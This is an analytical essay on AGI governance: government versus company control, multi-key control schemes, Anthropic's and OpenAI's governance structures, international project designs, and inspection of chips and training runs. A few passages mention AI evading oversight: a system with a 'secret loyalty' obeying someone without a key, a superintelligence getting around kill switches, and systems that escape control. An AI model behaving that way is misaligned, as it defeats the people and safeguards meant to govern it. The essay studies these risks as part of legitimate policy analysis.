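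In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue that a government that depends on a few powerful contractors may get worse technology at a higher price, and leaves itself exposed to their commercial interests. They want the state to have its own AI staff and computers without taking over the whole industry. Private companies would keep operating under stricter regulation, and the public sector would have an alternative when a supplier makes unacceptable demands.

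Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project is mostly about security. He thinks private companies cannot protect their models from foreign spies, and that decisions about a superintelligence need a proper chain of command rather than the judgement of a start-up's chief executive. Herd adds that governments are typically more patient than companies. A national project would not have to release a model early because a competitor had done so or because investors wanted revenue.

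This patience may not last in a race with another country. The Manhattan Project's scientists hurried because they feared a German bomb, and political leaders have elections, wars and rivals to worry about. A government can also run a project badly if it pays less than companies do, loses the best researchers, or uses secrecy rules to hide mistakes. These risks don't rule out public ownership, but voters would need a way to find out how well the project was going.

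### The case against government control

Opponents worry about what officials would do with AGI if no company could refuse them. Anthropic argued that a few uses of AI can undermine democratic values even when they are legal, because the law has not caught up with the technology. Amodei said he accepted that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions. But he did not think this obliged Anthropic to provide tools for uses it considered unsafe or dangerous to democracy.

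The Pentagon case also suggests that the government would face much less outside scrutiny if it owned the models. The public learned about the two restrictions, and two courts examined the dispute, because a private company said no to the Pentagon and then sued. If the Pentagon had built its own equivalent of Claude, there would have been no contract to break and no supplier to sue it. An employee who objected could resign or become a whistleblower, but speaking out about a secret project would risk prosecution.

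Courts are not a reliable check in an emergency, however. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label while it considered the case, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Judges may defer to the executive in the kind of crisis that would lead a government to seize AGI. A company would also find it harder to hold out for months if the government used the Defense Production Act to compel it instead of excluding it.

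Critics of the companies can fairly reply that private refusals are no substitute for democratic limits. Anthropic chose its two exceptions itself and could abandon them later. Another company's owner might have refused to let the military use AI to defend an ally. A legislative ban on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons protects citizens who oppose them better than one supplier's refusal to help. Until a legislature passes such a ban, though, a supplier's refusal may be the only obstacle.

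### Fewer holders or more checks

Government control would probably reduce the number of AGI holders. That makes a catastrophe less likely only if each government is not much more dangerous than each company it replaces. For example, two governments that were each five times as likely as a company to cause a catastrophe would pose as much risk as ten companies.

Governments could well be more dangerous than companies. A company that wants to sell its model to the world has little reason to start a war, whereas two governments that distrust each other might treat every advance by the other as a military threat. Herd considers this the main drawback of state control. He points out that the race between companies is already dangerous, but governments would bring a history of distrust, wars and atrocities to it. He fears that they might deploy AGI before they could control it, or get into a nuclear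 exchange by accident.

He also describes a better possibility, in which the United States and China might cooperate to limit AGI and share enough of the wealth it creates to persuade other countries to accept the arrangement. Washington and Moscow did something similar during the Cold War, when they competed fiercely but worked together to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Two governments could negotiate more easily than dozens of companies, and could enforce an agreement within their own borders. But this would also leave them with enormous power over everyone else, including their own citizens.

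State control reduces the number of those who hold AGI only if the state can keep the technology to itself. A government takeover might help AGI spread if it led researchers to leave the country, although it could also improve protection against theft.

Private control divides power among several decision-makers. Rival companies can expose one another's failures, employees can move to a competitor, and a company can take the government to court. These advantages depend on real competition. If one company pulled far ahead, its owner could have as much unchecked power as a president without having won an election. The government would then be the only domestic institution strong enough to restrain the owner, so it would be dangerous to keep the government weak in order to prevent it from abusing its power.

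How a government takes control therefore matters as well as whether it does. A licensing law can let officials stop a dangerous project and still allow the company to appeal in court, and it remains in force after a change of president. If the same officials act through sudden orders and private commitments, the president gets most of that power with fewer people able to object. Herd expects governments to act most forcefully once AGI seems imminent, when legislators would have the least time to write such a law.

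## How control could be divided

Several companies or governments could control one AGI together instead of competing for sole control, so that none of them could use it without the others. Critch and Krueger would call this multi/single delegation. It appeals to people who fear both too many parties holding AGI and too few, because it keeps the number of systems small without putting any one party in charge.

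### One system and several keys

Suppose five parties each hold a key to the same AGI, and the system carries out an order only if enough of them agree. Each has an independent 10% chance of backing an abuse and a 10% chance of blocking a proper use. The results depend on how many keys an order needs:

| Keys needed, out of five | Abuses that get through | Proper uses that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
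| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A sole holder with the same chances would make each mistake 10% of the time, more than ten times as often as a three-of-five rule would. Unanimity almost rules out abuse but blocks two proper uses in five. Adding keys can reduce both errors. If an order needs six keys out of nine, 0.006% of abuses get through and 0.8% of proper uses fail.

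These figures assume that the holders decide independently. If three of the five secretly work together, they can pass an abuse whenever they want one, so the three-of-five rule does no better than a sole holder. If only two collude, the rate of abuse rises from 0.9% to 2.8%. Under unanimity, three colluders raise the rate from 0.001% to only 0.1%, so a high threshold is especially useful when some holders are close allies.

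A threat or a war scare could sway all the holders at once. Suppose one decision in ten comes during a crisis, when each holder's chance of backing an abuse rises to 50%. A three-of-five rule then lets through half the abuses in a crisis and 5.8% overall. Requiring all five to agree lets through 3% in a crisis and 0.3% overall.

But higher thresholds also do more harm in an emergency. If an attack leaves each holder only a 50% chance of approving a proper response in time, a three-of-five rule fails half the time and unanimity fails 97% of the time. One remedy is to let one person act alone in an emergency, but that person would have as much power as a sole holder if they could also declare the emergency. It would be safer to limit emergency powers to defensive measures that all the holders approved beforehand, and to have them expire within hours.

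The holders could also make the system harder to start than to stop. If any one of them can shut it down, a majority cannot abuse it for long. However, if there are five holders and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly stopping a proper use, about 41% of proper uses will end early. Letting any holder shut the system down is therefore practical only if a mistaken shutdown does little damage.

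All of this depends on who controls access to the model. Cryptographers can split a decryption key into five pieces so that any three recover it and any two reveal nothing. This protects stored weights well, but operators normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Whoever controls the machines at that point might copy the weights or refuse to switch the system off. The engineers who write the access-control software and repair the servers also have power that doesn't depend on holding a key. A system with a secret loyalty could even obey someone who has no key.

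### The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI and Anthropic both divide control to some extent. Each is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors have to weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Each also has a separate body with power over the board.

OpenAI completed its conversion to this form in October 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It also received about a quarter of the company's shares, so it gains when OpenAI makes money. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began, which made the foundation a weaker check on the company than a separate board would have been.

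In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Fortune reports that former directors, testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, later said Altman had misled them. A jury decided the case against Musk in May 2026. The directors had the formal right to choose the chief executive, but they could not enforce their choice against people the company needed. If AI did most of OpenAI's research, the staff would have much less power to resist either a board or a chief executive.

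Anthropic's arrangement has more parts. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly own a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees can vote on a few limited matters.

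Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board will then have staggered three-year terms, which make a hostile takeover slower.

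The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. The filing also rules out any role for the trustees in daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

The trust's majority on Anthropic's board did not last long. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority, but one of them resigned in May. The LessWrong writer loops pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

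The trustees also choose their own successors, and they may have personal reasons to stay on good terms with the company. Tino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026 and later stepped down to take a job at Anthropic, according to the company. There is no sign of anything improper, but a trustee who hopes for a job there is less independent than owning no shares in the company would suggest. By late October the trust had four members: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a physicist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that this looks more like a group for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

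Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Before the filing, loops had found no such power in the company's charter, but assumed that the trust's unpublished agreement let a large majority of shareholders dissolve it. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust restrains a chief executive who has lost colleagues' confidence, but offers much less protection against a course that nearly everyone at Anthropic supports. The trust's public record has consisted mainly of appointments, so there is little evidence of how it would act in a serious dispute.

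Independent guardians can also fail. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. Fortune reports that critics of such arrangements warn of a "Ben & Jerry's risk", in which the guardians harm investors and defeat the purpose they were supposed to protect. A company trust may provide a useful second opinion, but nobody elects its members, and it would be a weak substitute for public control of an AGI that affects everyone.

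### One national project or several

Another way to divide control is to keep several AGI projects that can watch and compete with one another. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if the United States and its allies merged their projects.

A single project would have no Western rivals to race against, although teams within it might still compete. How much safer this would be depends on the alternative. If there were several projects, governments could regulate them to slow them down. Competition can also encourage some kinds of caution, because rivals have an incentive to expose one another's failures and customers may prefer a safer system if they can tell the difference.

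The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips might lengthen its lead and leave more time to slow down when AI becomes most dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, and might do so faster, or it might try to hold back the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project. If a government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, its leaders might find it politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

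Merging AI projects would leave fewer sets of weights to protect and more money to protect them. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing their weights in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 23%. A single project would lower the risk if its own chance was below that. However, it would be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to guard than the five had between them. Forethought expects a merger to help more against less capable thieves than against China, which is highly skilled and would have even more reason to try. A government could also give several companies its best protection without merging them.

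Merging Western AI companies into one project would concentrate power. No other Western company would have the expertise to expose abuses or secret loyalties, and the project would be closer to the White House than several companies could be. It would also have less reason to sell its best AI to everybody else. A government could require it to let competing firms adapt and sell its models, or to publish its assessments of risk. But officials can change these requirements, whereas a company with competitors has to offer people something good to stay in business.

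Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because of this concentration of power, though it is very uncertain. People who mainly fear misaligned AI may disagree, because they see each extra project as another chance for someone to build a system that escapes control, and think a slow, bureaucratic project could be an advantage. I think the case against merging is stronger if several projects can share safety rules and good security, because merging would then do little except remove competitors.

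### Designs for a multinational project

Foreign governments could supply some of the checks that a purely American project would lack. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours an international project, although the main concerns it raises include slow decisions and the risk that power would still be concentrated.

Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Other countries could join later, including China, and Taiwan would not be a founder, to make Chinese membership more likely. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would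 otherwise be. This would bring AGI sooner, but Forethought would accept that in return for more control over what happens next.

The United States would own 52% of the project. The other founders would share 15%, and all countries that accept the limits on training would share 10%. Newcomers could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to ownership, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or choosing the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

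Requiring the founders' consent could prevent the United States from making major decisions alone. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is more than two-thirds. The draft treaty in Forethought's proposal leaves out the consent requirement, so a major decision would need only two-thirds of the votes.

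The proposal backs up these rules with physical controls, in case the United States tried to take over. Half of the project's chips would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If engineers can make it work, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and at least six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. These are better safeguards than a promise, but they might fail when the members needed them, because half of the chips would still be in the United States and a system that was already running would not need to be decrypted again.

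The model for this is Intelsat, the international organisation that built and owned a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents it as a complement to the usual comparisons with the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory, since most uses of AGI will probably be commercial. Intelsat began in 1964 under a temporary agreement, which its members replaced with a permanent one in 1973. Intelsat is good evidence that the United States will share control of a strategic technology when partners bring money and markets. But the United States could not have used communications satellites to disarm the other members, so they had much less to lose if it broke its commitments than partners in an AGI project would.

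Other designs share different things:

| Design | Members | Votes | Ownership | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founding democracies, then others | By shares, with a US majority | Member countries and investors | Non-compliant countries lose AI-related trade |
| CERN-like laboratory | Any state that helps to pay | One per state | A shared laboratory that publishes its results | None against outside projects |
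| Exclusive consortium | Ideally every major power | Set by treaty | The consortium owns the only advanced AI | A worldwide ban on rival projects |
| Open global investment | Investors around the world | By shares, within limits set by a government | Shareholders of one or more companies | Company law, regulation and treaties |

The main objection to the Intelsat design is that the United States could decide most matters, and people in most of the world would have no real say. China might reasonably regard the project as a hostile alliance and speed up its own.

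A CERN-like laboratory would divide control more equally. The CERN model suits basic research, in which scientists gain from one another's published work, but a laboratory that published how to build AGI would help everyone who wanted to have it. If the laboratory kept its methods secret, it would lose much of what makes CERN attractive, and it would still have no power to stop companies from racing ahead.

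An exclusive consortium would stop all other advanced AI projects by making them illegal. That would reduce the number of holders of advanced AI more than any other design. But the United States and China would both have to give up their best projects, and if either refused, the ban would only slow the countries that obeyed it. If both agreed, no outside competitor could restrain the consortium's governing board, so its internal divisions would be the last protection against a world dictatorship.

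Nick Bostrom's open global investment model builds on existing institutions. One or more companies would develop AGI, people in many countries would own shares, and stronger corporate rules would protect the shareholders. A government would regulate or partner with the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom considers the model very imperfect but more practical than a new international body, especially if AGI is close.

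The main objection is that shares spread profits more widely than power. Anthropic's public shareholders have a financial stake, but the company warns in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes, as Lichtenberg reports. If shareholders had full voting rights, rich investors would have most of the votes. A foreign shareholder could also do little if the host government took the company over in a crisis.

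### Why rivals may refuse a good bargain

Under these designs, the leader would share something now or promise to share it later. A promise may not be enough, even if both sides would gain from keeping it.

Suppose two states, A and B, each receive half of a prize worth 100 a year, and A will soon have AGI. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning the whole prize, but the war permanently destroys a fifth of it. Over ten years, each state can expect 0.5 × 80 × 10 = 400 from fighting and 50 × 10 = 500 from an even split, so both should prefer the split.

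Next year, though, AGI will cut B's chance of winning a war to 5%. B could then expect to gain only 4 a year by fighting, so A could cut B's share to 4 and B would have to accept. Even if A handed over the whole prize this year, B would get only 100 + (9 × 4), or 136, over the ten years, so it does better to attack now. If B could rely on A to keep giving it 50 a year, there would be no war.

The political scientist James Fearon described this commitment problem in 1995 as one reason rational states fight. It can arise even if both sides have accurate information. A's leaders may mean to keep their promise, but B still has to worry that their successors will break it.

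In the example, peace can hold if B gets everything this year and keeps enough power to insist on at least 33 a year afterwards. Kill switches, divided weights and chips on B's own territory can help B keep that power, but only while A cannot replace what B controls. A superintelligent system might find a way around the kill switch or design chips that do not need B's equipment, and A might secretly build a second data centre.

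A weaker country should therefore bargain early. Forethought suggests that America's allies form a coalition before talks begin. They could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI, or start a joint project of their own. A threat to cut off chips is much more powerful before the United States has AGI than afterwards. But these threats could also push the United States to go ahead alone, so the allies would have to ask for safeguards that left it better off than a solo project would.

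### Whether growth would make sharing cheap

AGI might make the world so rich that the winner could satisfy everyone else at little cost. If the project's profits reached $100 trillion a year, a little less than the world's output today, the 10% that Forethought reserves for countries in good standing would pay out $10 trillion, or about $1,200 for every person on Earth.

The case for sharing looks even stronger if extra money matters less to people who are already rich. Suppose each doubling of a country's wealth brings the same benefit. Growing a hundredfold is then worth 6.6 doublings, and giving away 10% of the resulting wealth takes away only 0.15 of a doubling. The country should give away that 10% even if doing so only removes a 2.3% risk of losing all the growth.

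This argument works well for food, medicine and comfort, but badly for security and influence, which depend on how one country compares with another. Two countries that both become a hundred times richer are no safer from each other.

Growth also increases what a winner can take. In the example of A and B, suppose the prize grows tenfold from the second year. B can expect at most 460 from peace over the ten years, because it would get 40 instead of 4 in each year after the first. Attacking immediately would give it an even chance of getting 80 this year and 800 in each later year, worth 3,640 on average. A government that mainly wanted its people to live well might accept 40, which is close to the 50 it gets today, but one that wanted an equal share would have more reason to fight than it would without the growth.

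A leader may also gain power before wealth. Its software could improve within months, while factories take longer to build, so a rival might have to decide whether to attack when it had only been promised a share of the new wealth. Wealth makes a generous leader more likely to share, but the leader could still change their mind.

### What inspectors could check

Even imperfect verification can make an agreement safer. In the earlier example of a trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it is at least 58% sure its rival will too. Suppose the state initially sees a 50% chance that its rival is cheating, and inspectors catch half of all cheats without ever raising a false alarm. If the inspectors find nothing, the state can be 67% sure that its rival is complying, which is above the threshold, so it should hold back.

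Chips are the easiest thing to check, because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later visit data centres to confirm that it is where its owner claims. They would find it much harder to trace chips that were sold before recording began or smuggled since.

Very large training runs are also hard to hide. Forethought's draft treaty would require permission for any run above 10²⁷ operations, about 15 times Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5. A run of that size would need about 290,000 H100 chips for 100 days, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The chips would draw roughly 400 megawatts, as much as a small power station produces. Satellite pictures and electricity records could reveal a site that big.

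Someone evading the limit could do the same run more slowly, using 29,000 chips and a tenth of the power for a little under three years. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, then in two years a run just below the limit will be as useful as one nine times larger is now. Forethought would therefore let the project change the limit, but an agreement with a rival outside the project would need a way to revise the limit quickly.

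Inspectors could check what the chips in a declared data centre are doing. A developer could save copies of its model at regular intervals during training and record the training data. Inspectors would then repeat a few short stretches of the training to see whether they got the same results. Matching results would show that the records were genuine, but not that the developer had declared all its chips. The inspection could also expose valuable methods to a rival, so states would probably want trusted equipment that confirmed the result without revealing the details.

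Some things would remain very hard to verify. A small team can discover a better algorithm without a large data centre. Someone can copy a finished model onto a few disks and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Inspectors might not be able to tell whether a cluster is serving customers or generating training data for the next model, since both involve running the current one. They also cannot know what a holder will order its AI to do next year.

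At the end of 2026, the world was ready for only the simplest of these checks. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to give embedded evaluators access, and the companies in the White House Accord had promised to hire outside auditors. These evaluators and auditors could check safety work at American companies, but they did not inspect on behalf of a foreign government. The United States and China had announced no inspections of each other's AI data centres. Researchers had proposed ways to prove what a chip had computed, but no rival states relied on them to enforce an agreement. Counting new chips and visiting large sites requires political consent more than new technology. Every month without a register adds chips that inspectors would later have to find.
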